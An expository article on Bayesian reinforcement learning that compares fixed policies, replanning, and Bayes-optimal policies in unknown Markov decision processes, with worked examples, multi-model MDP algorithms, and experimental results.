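# When a policy that never learns matches a Bayes-optimal one in an unknown Markov decision process

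## The setting: an unknown environment, a prior and four kinds of policy

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. At each step the agent observes a state, picks an action and collects a reward. The process then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. If the agent knows these probabilities and rewards, standard planning algorithms can find the best way to act, but often it does not know them. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of an online shop that must decide which products to suggest before it knows how customers respond.

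The Bayesian approach gives such an agent a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be facing. The agent can then commit to a plan before the first step or let its choices depend on what it observes. Averaged over the distribution, adapting to observations sometimes gives exactly the same return as committing to a plan, even though the two give different returns in almost any particular MDP.

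### Environments, policies and returns

An *environment* is one fully specified MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for every state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$, and an expected reward $r(s,a)$. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and in general it may use everything the agent has observed so far. A *fixed policy* uses only the current state and the time step. It may prescribe different actions for the same state at steps 3 and 30, but that change is set in advance and doesn't depend on the rewards or transitions observed in between.

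The *horizon* $T$ is the number of steps the agent has. The *return* is the sum of the rewards it collects,

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma=1$ all steps count equally. With $\gamma=0.95$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.60 of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to $1/(1-0.95)=20$. Both quantities bear directly on the worth of learning, since information helps only if enough later steps remain, with enough weight, to use it in.

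### From prior to belief

The *prior*, written $b_0$, is the agent's initial probability distribution over environments. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (Dimitrakakis, 2011) treats the true MDP as a single draw from this distribution at the start of the experiment. The environment then stays fixed, and only the agent's information about it changes.

People interpret the prior in different ways. In Van Hee's (1978) monograph on controlling Markov chains with unknown transition laws, it can be a weight function that expresses how much the decision maker cares about each possible case. In the training schemes that Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) survey in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, it is the actual distribution from which the designer draws one task after another. The calculations are the same under every interpretation, but the case for judging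 a policy by its average is stronger under some than others.

After each observation the agent applies Bayes' rule and obtains its *belief*, the updated distribution over environments. If it took action $a$ in state $s$ and landed in $s'$, the new weight of environment $m$ is

$$b'(m)=\frac{b(m)\,P_m(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_{n}b(n)\,P_{n}(s'\mid s,a)} .$$

If the rewards are also unknown, the update also multiplies by the probability of the observed reward. This is enough for a short list of candidate environments. If an unknown probability could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the usual prior is a Beta distribution, because Bayes' rule then reduces to counting outcomes.

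Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, use a process with two states and two actions, where each action either leaves the process in its current state or moves it to the other. Let $p$ be the unknown probability that action 1, taken in state 1, leaves the process there. The prior Beta(1,1) gives every value of $p$ the same weight. The mean of Beta($\alpha,\beta$) is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, so the agent at first expects a stay with probability 1/2. If it takes action 1 and the process stays, $\alpha$ goes up by one, the belief becomes Beta(2,1), and the agent expects another stay with probability 2/3. If the process jumps on the next try, the belief becomes Beta(2,2). Its mean is 1/2 again, but extreme values of $p$ have less weight than they did at the start. With more than two possible next states, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta, with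 one count for each state. Counts of (1,1,1) become (1,2,1) after a move to the second state, and the predicted probabilities become 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

### Learning as planning in a known process

The agent does not know its environment, but it does know its own belief, and it can work out in advance how each possible observation would change that belief. So the pair of physical state and belief can serve as the state of a larger MDP in which nothing is unknown. This is the *Bayes-adaptive MDP*. From the pair $(s,b)$, action $a$ leads to $s'$ with the belief-averaged probability

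$$P_b(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_m b(m)\,P_m(s'\mid s,a),$$

and the new belief $b'$ then follows from Bayes' rule with no further randomness. In Duff and Barto's process, action 1 leads from state 1 with belief Beta(1,1) either to state 1 with Beta(2,1) or to state 2 with Beta(1,2), each with probability 1/2.

Ordinary dynamic programming now applies. With $k$ steps left, the highest achievable value satisfies

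$$V_k(s,b)=\max_a\Big[r_b(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_b(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s',b')\Big],$$

with $V_0=0$ and $r_b$ for the reward averaged over the belief. (If the rewards carry information, the sum runs over them too.) Learning enters through the $b'$ on the right. An action that earns little now can still come out best if it leads to beliefs from which the agent can earn more, and the equation settles that trade without a separate bonus for exploring. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, attach the whole history to the state instead of the belief. That gives the same optimum, since the history determines the belief, though counts are more compact.

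Ghavamzadeh and colleagues calculate that if every state can follow every other, the number of reachable pairs grows as the number of states raised to the power of the horizon, which is about a million for two states and 20 steps. Merging histories with equal counts reduces this number, but most problems of practical size still cannot be solved exactly.

Thompson posed the bandit problem in 1933, and Bellman took it up in 1956. In this problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and there is no physical state to keep track of. Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, described a general state made up of a physical part and an "information pattern". They made it computable for a random quantity that is 0 or 1 with unknown probability by reducing the information pattern to two integers, the number of ones and the number of zeros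 so far. Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, gave an early Bayesian treatment of uncertain MDPs, as did Martin's book *Bayesian decision problems and Markov chains* (1967). Van Hee reports that Martin's examples took a very long time to compute even with just two states and two actions, and that Hinderer gave the first systematic proof that the enlarged process is equivalent to the original problem in 1970. Later authors usually cite Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, for the name "Bayes-adaptive". The enlarged state has hardly changed since, and *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses it for an agent that maximises the probability of meeting a formal specification.

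### Two ways to evaluate a policy

Write $V_m(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $m$. If $m$ is the environment the agent is actually in, this is the policy's *realized-environment value*. Its *prior-expected value* is the average of these numbers over the prior:

$$V_{b_0}(\pi)=\sum_m b_0(m)\,V_m(\pi).$$

Suppose there are two environments with prior probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. One policy earns 10 in the first and 2 in the second, so its prior-expected value is $0.3\times10+0.7\times2=4.4$. Another earns 4.4 in both. The two policies have the same prior-expected value, but the first policy earns more than the second in the first environment and less in the second environment.

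Van Hee notes that, except in trivial cases, no single policy is at least as good as every other for every value of the unknown parameter. Choosing a policy therefore requires a criterion, and averaging is one option. A policy that is best on average can still be poor for the actual environment.

The value that an agent calculates inside an averaged model is easy to confuse with these two numbers. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, distinguish this "subjective" value from the value of the resulting policy in the underlying MDP. It need not equal the policy's prior-expected value either, because averaging the models and averaging the returns are different operations.

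### The four policies

| Policy | What its actions depend on | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-mean | State and time step | Average the transition probabilities and rewards over the prior, once, and solve the resulting MDP |
| Best fixed | State and time step | Find the fixed policy with the highest prior-expected value |
| Replanning | State, time step and belief | At every step, average over the current belief, solve the resulting MDP as if it were the truth, and take the action it recommends |
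| Bayes-optimal | State, time step and belief | Solve the Bayes-adaptive MDP |

Averaging over the prior gives a single MDP, the *prior-mean model*. The policy that is optimal in this model is fixed, but Dimitrakakis points out that it generally differs from the best fixed policy. Research on "multi-model MDPs" studies how to find the best fixed policy. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) defends the restriction to fixed policies because they are easier to compute, analyse and deploy, and reports that its fixed policies beat the history-dependent ones that existing algorithms produced. This result compares the policies that the algorithms found, not the best policies in each class. The best history-dependent policy cannot be worse than the best fixed one, because history-dependent policies include fixed ones, but an approximate search of the larger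 class can easily return something worse.

The replanning policy needs the most care because people describe both it and the prior-mean policy as acting on a mean model. The prior-mean agent computes the mean once and keeps it, while the replanning agent recomputes it after every observation. When action 1 has left Duff and Barto's process in state 1 once, the chance of another stay is still 1/2 under the prior-mean model, but the replanning agent now estimates it at 2/3. Ma and Lee describe their "mean MDP" as one that "fixes the belief during planning", which is accurate but easy to misread, because the belief is constant within each calculation and changes between calculations. The replanning policy is therefore a learning policy, and a result about the prior-mean policy does not carry over to it.

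A replanning agent learns from whatever happens to it but never acts in order to learn. Duff and Barto trace the method to a 1965 report by Cozzolino, Gonzalez-Zubieta and Miller, who had already noticed that if a very good course of action looks bad at first, the agent may never gather the evidence to correct that impression. Dimitrakakis observed something similar in 10,000 simulated runs of the Chain task, a test problem in which the large reward lies at the far end of a row of states. The replanning policy had a high probability of settling into an inferior routine.

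The *Bayes-optimal policy* has the highest prior-expected value of all policies, fixed or learning. Its value is therefore at least as high as that of the best fixed policy, and the difference between the two is the *value of learning*. The prior-mean policy cannot beat the best fixed policy on average. The replanning policy may do better or worse on average than either the best fixed policy or the prior-mean policy. These orderings may not hold in a particular environment.

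### What the state records

Whether a policy counts as fixed depends on what the state contains. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) concerns how to distribute practice attempts over questions while training a language model. Each question has an unknown chance of success with a Beta(1,1) prior. The original state was a record of earlier outcomes, and the formulation drops it because the belief counts contain all the same information. A policy that looked only at that original state would appear memoryless but could still respond to evidence.

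A state can also contain too little information. Van Hee explains that the number of customers in a waiting line does not determine how many arrived in the last period if the number served is random. An agent that tracks only the length of the line therefore loses evidence about the arrival rate. It should instead update its belief on everything it observes, including information that is not in the physical state.

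Even an ordinary physical state carries some evidence. If Duff and Barto's process is still in state 1 after one use of action 1, that alone favours high values of $p$, and a fixed policy can have a suitable response built in. A fixed policy never learns in the sense that it keeps no record beyond the present state. It still responds to that state, so it is less rigid than a sequence of actions chosen entirely in advance. Bellman and Kalaba contrast such a sequence with choosing stage by stage, and remark that the two procedures are equivalent in a deterministic process but only in special situations in a random one. Research on combinatorial optimisation draws a similar line between "non-adaptive" and "adaptive" policies. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) measures the difference by a worst-case ratio, the "adaptivity gap", whereas the value of learning is a difference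 in return for one given prior.

### A safe action and an untried one

The running example has a single state, so a fixed policy can get no evidence about the environment from the state. The agent has two actions and $T$ steps. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The untried action always gives a reward of 1 in the good environment and 0 in the bad one, and the prior probability of the good environment is 10%. The agent knows all of this except which environment it is in. It sees each reward as it arrives and can switch actions without penalty, and the environment never changes. Rewards at all steps count equally unless a discount factor appears.

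Choosing between one known and one unknown option is a classic bandit problem. *The Sequential Design of Bernoulli Experiments Including Switching Costs* treats a harder version, in which both options succeed or fail at random and every switch costs something. Without the noise, one trial of the untried action settles the matter. After a reward of 1, Bayes' rule gives the good environment probability

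$$\frac{0.1\times1}{0.1\times1+0.9\times0}=1,$$

and after a reward of 0 it gives probability 0. The safe action pays the same in both environments and leaves the belief at 10%. Only three beliefs can ever occur, so exact values for all four policies are within reach of hand calculation.

The agent can thus learn exactly which environment it is in with a single step, at the risk of earning no reward on that step. Is there any horizon at which a policy that ignores all evidence does as well on average as the best policy that uses it? More generally, what must be true of a prior and a set of environments for learning to have no value, and how much is learning worth otherwise? And what does a tie on average imply for an agent that acts in only one of the environments?

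## Valuing a policy that never updates

Measuring the value of learning requires knowing the value of the best policy that never learns. A fixed policy's prior-expected value is defined as the result of evaluating the policy in each environment and then averaging those values over the prior.

The calculation inside a single environment is routine. If $\pi_t(s)$ is the policy's action in state $s$ at step $t$, the states in environment $m$ form an ordinary Markov chain, and the value follows by working backwards from the end:

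$$V_{m,t}(s)=r_m(s,\pi_t(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_m(s'\mid s,\pi_t(s))\,V_{m,t+1}(s'),\qquad V_{m,T}=0.$$

In the running example, choosing a fixed policy means choosing in advance the number $n$ of the $T$ steps that go to the untried action. The policy earns $n+0.5(T-n)$ in the good environment and $0.5(T-n)$ in the bad one. With weights 0.1 and 0.9, the average is $0.5T-0.4n$, so the best fixed policy always takes the safe action and has value $0.5T$.

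A policy can also be evaluated once, in the prior-mean model obtained by averaging the environments, rather than in many environments. In the running example, the untried action yields a reward of 0.1 per step in that model, and the result is again $0.5T-0.4n$. In other problems the two procedures give different results, and the difference is sometimes large enough to make the prior-mean policy a bad choice.

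### When the shortcut is exact

Consider a run that starts in $s_0$ and passes through $s_1,\dots,s_t$ while the agent takes the actions $a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}$ that its fixed policy prescribes. Its probability in environment $m$ is a product of transition probabilities, so its prior probability is the average of that product:

$$\Pr(s_1,\dots,s_t)=\mathbb E_{m\sim b_0}\Big[\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}P_m(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k)\Big].$$

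In the prior-mean model the same run has the probability

$$\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}\mathbb E_{m\sim b_0}\big[P_m(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k)\big],$$

which is a product of averages. The two expressions agree if the parameters of different state-action pairs are independent under the prior and no run uses the same pair twice.

To prove this, note that without repeats every factor belongs to a different state-action pair. Independence then allows the expectation to pass through the product. The reward at step $t$ belongs to yet another pair, so the argument covers unknown rewards too:

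$$\mathbb E\Big[\prod_{k<t}P_m(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k)\;r_m(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\prod_{k<t}\mathbb E\big[P_m(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k)\big]\;\mathbb E\big[r_m(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The policy's value is the sum of these terms, each times $\gamma^t$, over all steps and all possible runs. If the terms agree one by one, the values agree. And because this holds for every fixed policy, the prior-mean policy is then also a best fixed policy. (It does not follow that learning is worthless, which is a separate matter.)

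*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) uses these two assumptions to show that a policy's average value equals its value in the average model. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same assumptions, and attributes parameter independence to Dearden and colleagues (1999) and the assumption that no state is revisited to O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018).

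In a small process from Luis and colleagues, the unknown probabilities are $\delta$, which is 0.7 or 0.6, and $\beta$, which is 0.5 or 0.4. All four combinations are equally likely, so the average of $\delta\beta$ is exactly $0.65\times0.45=0.2925$. If the high values always occurred together, and likewise the low values, the average would be 0.295. A run that used $\delta$ twice would have probability 0.425, compared with $0.65^2=0.4225$ in the mean model. The mean model's error is the covariance of the two factors, or the variance when one factor is used twice. Both are small here because the candidate values are close together.

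Luis and colleagues call the ban on revisits non-restrictive because adding the time step to the state prevents any state from recurring. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the same construction for finite-horizon problems. It is harmless when the MDP is known, but in an unknown MDP it removes revisits while leaving different states with dependent parameters. For example, if one unknown probability governs a state at both step 1 and step 2, the two time-stamped copies are different states that share that parameter. The construction would restore the shortcut if new parameters were drawn at every step, but here the parameters stay fixed.

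By Bayes' rule, the prior probability of a run is the product of the updated predictions along it, so valuing a policy requires updating even if the agent following it never updates. In Duff and Barto's two-state process with a Beta(1,1) prior, action 1 leaves the process in state 1 twice in a row with probability $1/2\times2/3=1/3$. The prior-mean model uses 1/2 both times and wrongly gives 1/4.

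None of this matters if the agent knows the transition probabilities and only the rewards are uncertain. The probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$ is then the same in every environment, and the prior-expected value is

$$V_{b_0}(\pi)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_s \Pr(s_t=s)\;\mathbb E_{m\sim b_0}\big[r_m(s,\pi_t(s))\big].$$

This is linear in the rewards, so their averages are enough to compute it, even if the rewards depend strongly on one another or the agent collects the same one many times. Grand-Clément makes the corresponding point about optimisation: for MDPs with the same transitions, maximising a weighted sum of their values reduces to solving one MDP with weighted rewards. The shortcut therefore works in the running example, where the untried action can recur at every step but the transitions are known.

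### Survival: one unknown probability, used three times

Suppose an agent can either retire immediately for a total reward of 1.2 or start three steps of work that it cannot quit. It survives each step with probability $q$ and earns 1 for each step it survives. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to each of $q=0$ and $q=1$.

If $q=1$, work brings in 3, and if $q=0$ it brings in nothing, so its prior-expected value is 1.5. In the prior-mean model $q$ is 0.5 and work is worth only

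$$0.5+0.5^2+0.5^3=0.875.$$

An agent that follows the prior-mean policy therefore retires with 1.2 and gives up 0.3 on average. In the mean model, survival depends on a new coin toss at each step, whereas the real problem has only one toss, before the first step, so an agent that survives once will survive all three.

The correct value is $\mathbb E[q]+\mathbb E[q^2]+\mathbb E[q^3]$, which depends on more than the prior's mean. If $q$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the prior-mean model is the same as before, but the value of work is now $1/2+1/3+1/4\approx1.083$, so retiring is right. A calculation that uses only the mean gives the same action under both priors, so it is wrong for one of them.

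The mean model can undervalue, but never overvalue, a plan that relies on repeated success with the same unknown probability $q$. This is because $q^k$ is a convex function of $q$ for $k \geq 1$, so its average is at least the $k$-th power of the average. The gap can become very large over long horizons. Suppose an agent survives each step with probability $q$, earns 1 at every step while alive, including the current one, and has a discount factor of 0.95. Its value is $1/(1-0.95q)$, which is 20 for $q=1$ and 1 for $q=0$. If these two cases are equally likely, the average value is 10.5, while the mean model uses $q=0.5$ and gives 1.9.

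With a continuous prior, there are infinitely many environments to average over, so exact evaluation is rarely possible. One remedy is to average over a sample of environments drawn from the prior. Another is to compute the policy's value in the mean model and correct it. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a result by Mannor and colleagues (2007), who approximate the bias and variance of that value when the uncertainty about transitions is Dirichlet.

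### Two doors: different probabilities that depend on each other

The shortcut can also fail when no parameter recurs. An agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.1, or enter a corridor with two doors and receive 1 if both open. Only the first door opens in one of two equally likely environments, and only the second opens in the other.

In the prior-mean model each door opens with probability 0.5, so entering is worth $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, more than the sure 0.1. But no agent can reach the prize in either environment, so entering always earns 0 and the prior-mean policy does worse than taking the sure 0.1. In the survival example, by contrast, the agent who retired was better off when $q$ was 0.

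The individual door probabilities are correct, and the agent uses each of them at most once. But the mean model omits the fact that one door opens exactly when the other does not. If the doors were independent, 0.25 would be right, and if they always opened or stayed shut together, entering would be worth 0.5. All three cases have the same prior-mean model. Dimitrakakis remarks that the mean of a set of MDPs may not belong to the set. Here it does not, because a corridor in which each door opens half the time is not among the environments the agent might face.

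### Looking for a better fixed policy

Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021), in *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, study the search for the best fixed policy, with medicine as their main application. Published models of cardiovascular risk conflict, and a doctor may want one treatment plan that does well across all of them but is no more complicated than a plan based on a single model. The *weighted value problem* is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises $W(\pi)$, the weighted sum of its values across the models. If the weights are prior probabilities, $W(\pi)$ is the prior-expected value, and the fixed policy that maximises it is the best fixed policy. Some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any randomised one.

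Dimitrakakis's *multi-MDP backward induction* is a fast way to look for such a policy. It resembles ordinary dynamic programming, except that it keeps a separate value table for each environment:

1. Set $V_m(s)=0$ after the last step, for every environment $m$ and state $s$.
2. Go back one step. For every state, action and environment, calculate $Q_m(s,a)$, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, using that environment's own transitions and value table.
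3. Average these numbers with the prior weights, $Q(s,a)=\sum_m b_0(m)Q_m(s,a)$, and in each state choose the action with the highest average.
4. Set $V_m(s)=Q_m(s,a^*)$ in every environment, where $a^*$ is the action just chosen, even in environments where another action would be better.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the first step of the problem.

Keeping a separate table for each environment solves both examples above. At the second door, going on is worth 0 in the environment where only the first door opens and 1 in the other. One step earlier, the procedure multiplies each value by the chance of passing the first door, which is 1 in the former environment and 0 in the latter. Entering is therefore worth 0 in both, and the agent takes the sure 0.1. The mean model averages the two values to 0.5 at the second door and so loses the difference between the environments. In the survival example,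 the separate tables give 3 and 0 for work, which average to 1.5.

The extra computation is modest, since the work per step grows linearly with the number of environments. Dimitrakakis compared the resulting policies with the prior-mean policy for a range of beliefs over eight MDPs. The new policies had a much higher value when the belief was spread out, and the two coincided when most of the probability lay on one MDP.

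### Why backward induction is greedy

Step 3 uses the prior weights in every state and at every time. But the current state is evidence about the environment. The strength of that evidence depends on the agent's earlier actions, which a backward pass has not yet determined.

Steimle's thesis *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity* (2019), which calls the same scheme Weight-Select-Update, gives an example in which this matters. Environment 1 has weight 0.8 and environment 2 has 0.2. From state A, action 1 leads to state B with probability 0.1 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2, while action 2 leads there with probability 0.1 in both. In B, action 1 earns a reward of 1 only in environment 2, and action 2 earns it only in environment 1. A run that doesn't reach B earns nothing.

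| Action in A | Action in B | Value in environment 1 | Value in environment 2 | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |

(The thesis prints 0.72 for the best policy, which is 0.9 times the weight of the wrong environment.)

Backward induction starts in B and selects action 2, which wins with probability 0.8 under the prior weights. Both actions in A are then worth 0.08, so the resulting policy achieves less than half of the best possible value. The mistake is using the prior weights at B. An agent that takes action 1 in A reaches B with probability $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9=0.26$, and 0.18 of this comes from environment 2. On arrival, environment 2 therefore has a probability of about 69%, not 20%, and action 1 is the better choice there.

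The prior-mean policy, which takes action 1 in A and action 2 in B, does no better. Its value in the prior-mean model is $0.26\times0.8=0.208$, but its prior-expected value is only 0.08. The greedy procedure computes the right value for the policy it returns, because step 4 evaluates the chosen actions in each environment. Dimitrakakis also bounds the gap between the policy's value and the Bayes-optimal value when beliefs change little.

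*Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* corrects the weights by starting from some policy and alternating two passes until the value stops rising. The forward pass calculates the joint probability, under the current policy, that $m$ is the environment and the process is in state $s$ at step $t$. The backward pass then chooses new actions using these probabilities as weights instead of the prior. No round can make the policy worse, so the procedure always ends.

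The procedure may still end at a suboptimal policy. In Steimle's example, suppose the starting policy takes action 1 in A and action 2 in B. The joint weights at B are 0.08 and 0.18, so the backward pass switches to action 1 there, and the value rises to the optimal 0.18. But if the starting policy takes action 2 in both states, the weights at B are 0.08 and 0.02, and action 2 remains the best choice there. Changing the action in A alone gains nothing. Only changing both actions at once would help, and the procedure never does that.

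### Why no quick method always succeeds

A better algorithm could avoid this trap, but the weighted value problem is NP-hard for fixed policies, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Steimle's proof uses the classic logic problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. An example of a clause is "$u_1$ is true, or $u_2$ is true, or $u_4$ is false". The corresponding decision problem has one state for each variable, which the agent visits in order, and two actions, "true" and "false". There is one environment for each clause. If the agent's action satisfies the clause, the run ends with no penalty. Otherwise, the agent moves on to the next variable. A run that gets past the last variable receives a penalty of 1.

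A deterministic fixed policy therefore assigns a value to each variable, and its average cost is zero exactly when that assignment satisfies every clause. Each environment is easy to solve alone because it involves only one clause. The problem is hard only because the policy must use the same actions in every environment.

Exact methods exist for small problems. The most successful one in Steimle's thesis, a branch-and-bound search, starts by giving every environment its own optimal policy. The average of those policies' values is an upper bound, because no agent can do better than one that knows which environment it is in. The search then forces the environments to share an action in one state at one step, then in another, and drops any branch whose upper bound is below the value of the best policy found so far.

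### What the mean model costs in practice

Steimle calls solving the prior-mean model the *mean value problem*. The loss from doing so is the *value of the stochastic solution*, a term from stochastic programming:

$$\text{VSS}=W(\text{best fixed policy})-W(\text{prior-mean policy}).$$

The formula uses prior-expected values for both policies, so the VSS is never negative. It is 0.3 in the survival example, 0.1 in the two-door example and 0 in the running example. Since both policies are fixed, the VSS measures only the quality of a plan and excludes anything an agent could gain by learning.

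The main experiment in Steimle's thesis concerns a machine that wears out. The machine has six levels of quality, and at each of six decision times the owner can do nothing, pay 5 for a modest repair or pay 8 for a better one. Running costs depend on the machine's quality. Left alone, the machine gets worse with an average probability of 0.8 and otherwise stays the same. The modest repair improves it with an average probability of 0.6.

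Steimle generated alternative models of the machine by drawing transition probabilities from Dirichlet distributions around these averages. A concentration parameter controls how much the models differ. A probability with mean 0.8 has a standard deviation across models of 0.33 when the concentration is 0.5, and 0.09 when it is 20. Steimle generated 20 random instances for each combination of four concentrations and three numbers of models, 240 in all. The branch-and-bound search solved 235 of them to within 0.01% of the optimum in under five minutes each. The table gives the average and then the largest VSS over each set of 20 instances, as a percentage improvement over the cost of the prior-mean policy.

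| Concentration | 10 models | 20 models | 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.69 / 7.46 | 3.36 / 6.66 | 2.77 / 5.79 |
| 1 | 2.15 / 5.55 | 2.07 / 5.31 | 1.37 / 3.90 |
| 10 | 0.03 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.00 / 0.08 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.03 |

How much the models disagree matters far more than how many there are. At concentrations of 10 and 20, the prior-mean policy is practically optimal. This fits the factorization identity, in which the errors are variances and covariances that shrink as the models approach their mean. The losses also tend to fall as the number of models grows, probably because Steimle drew the probabilities for each state and action independently. Any correlations among ten models are therefore due to chance, and they shrink in a larger sample.

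Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, ran a similar experiment on 480 instances with between four and eight states and concentrations from 0.1 to 100. They again found a substantial VSS when the models differed widely and very little at concentrations of 10 and above. Their search started from the prior-mean policy and stopped within 1% of the optimum, so it could have missed a loss of less than 1%. They caution that the figures may reflect the structure of this one maintenance problem.

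Steimle found that on random problems with a base size of four states, four actions, four models and four steps, the prior-mean policy lost 3.5% on average but 51.9% in the worst case. Greedy backward induction lost less than 0.01% on average and 1.0% at worst, so its limitation seldom matters on problems of this kind.

*Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* reports an even wider spread. On a pest-control problem with 51 states, the average return on new environments was −704 for the prior-mean policy, −542 for greedy backward induction and −361 for coordinate ascent. An agent that knew the true environment would have averaged −168. On an inventory problem and an HIV treatment problem, the three methods performed about the same.

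The maintenance experiments barely test failures caused by dependence between the transition probabilities of different states and actions. They draw these probabilities independently for each state and action, so the prior-mean policy can go wrong mainly because the machine returns to the same state and the same probability applies again. Steimle names dependence as a case that still needs study. Such dependence makes the prior-mean policy enter the corridor with two doors, and we should expect it whenever a single hidden cause, such as a defect in the machine, affects several transitions at once.

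## Valuing a policy that learns

A learning policy, unlike a fixed one, chooses its later actions based on what it has observed by then, so calculating its value requires considering every belief it might reach. Dynamic programming in the Bayes-adaptive MDP does this.

Let $P_b(r,s'\mid s,a)$ be the belief-averaged probability of receiving reward $r$ and moving to $s'$, and let $b'$ be the belief after Bayes' rule has taken both into account. With $k$ steps left, the value of a learning policy $\pi$ is

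$$V^{\pi}_k(s,b)=\sum_{r,s'}P_b(r,s'\mid s,\pi(s,b))\,\big[r+\gamma V^{\pi}_{k-1}(s',b')\big].$$

This value equals the average of $V_m(\pi)$ over the prior, because the product of the updated predictions along a run is the run's probability under the prior. Replacing the policy's own action with a maximum over actions gives the Bellman equation for the Bayes-optimal value $V_k(s,b)$. Both equations are exact for every prior, unlike the shortcut that uses the prior-mean model.

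### Solving the running example

The running example has one physical state, so its value depends only on the belief and the number of steps left. If the agent knows that the environment is good, it takes the untried action throughout and earns $V_k(1)=k$. If it knows that the environment is bad, it plays safe and earns $V_k(0)=0.5k$. At the prior belief of 10% the Bellman equation becomes

$$V_k(0.1)=\max\big\{\,0.5+V_{k-1}(0.1),\;\;0.1\,k+0.45\,(k-1)\,\big\}.$$

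The second term is the value of testing the untried action now. With probability 0.1, the test gives a reward of 1, and the agent also receives 1 at every later step. With probability 0.9, the test gives no reward, and the agent returns to the safe action for the remaining $k-1$ steps.

Backward induction starts from the last step, where the safe action is worth 0.5 and a test is worth 0.1. With two steps left, the safe action is worth 1.0 and a test 0.65. With eight left, the values are 4.0 and 3.95, and with nine, both are 4.5. With ten left, a test is worth 5.05, while taking the safe action first is worth $0.5+4.5=5.0$. Testing remains better with more than ten steps left.

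It remains to check that the agent shouldn't play safe for a while and test later. If it plays safe for $j$ steps first, it earns

$$0.5j+0.55(T-j)-0.45=0.55T-0.45-0.05j,$$

so every step of delay loses 0.05. A test costs 0.4 on average whenever the agent makes it, because it gives up 0.5 for an expected 0.1. In return it brings an average of $0.1\times0.5=0.05$ at each later step. Playing safe reveals nothing about the environment and leaves fewer steps in which to use the answer, so the agent should test at the first step or never.

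The test makes up its initial loss after $0.4/0.05=8$ later steps, so the break-even horizon is nine. At $T=5$, staying safe earns 2.5 and testing first earns 2.3. At $T=9$, both earn 4.5. At $T=20$, staying safe earns 10 and testing first earns 10.55. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general rule that a Bayes-adaptive policy explores when the expected benefit of resolving uncertainty exceeds the action's expected loss.

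With an infinite horizon and discount factor $\gamma$, staying safe is worth $0.5/(1-\gamma)$ and testing first is worth $(0.1+0.45\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. If $H=1/(1-\gamma)$, these values are $0.5H$ and $0.55H-0.45$, the same formulas as in the finite problem with $H$ in place of $T$. The two are equal at $\gamma=8/9$, where $H=9$. At $\gamma=0.95$, $H=20$ and the values are 10 and 10.55, the same as in the finite problem with $T=20$.

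The break-even point also depends on the prior. If the good environment has probability $p$, the Bayes-optimal value is the larger of $0.5T$ and $0.5(T-1)+0.5(T+1)p$, so testing is worthwhile once $p$ exceeds $1/(T+1)$. With 20 steps, that threshold is just under 5%. As a function of $p$, the value is flat up to the threshold and then rises in a straight line. Steimle proves that the optimal value is always piecewise linear and convex in the belief. Each policy's value is linear in the belief because it is an average over environments, and the optimal value at each belief is the maximum of these lines.

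### Thompson sampling

The Bayes-optimal policy learns only when the expected benefit outweighs the reward lost by learning. Other learning policies can gather evidence at the wrong time and do worse than a policy that never learns.

Thompson sampling is a popular example. At each step, the agent samples an environment from its current belief and takes the action that is optimal in that environment. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) recommends it over two simpler methods. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimated reward, may repeat a well-understood action forever and never try a promising one. An agent that sometimes picks an action at random explores, but it keeps trying actions that are very unlikely to be best. Thompson sampling explores an action less as evidence against it accumulates.

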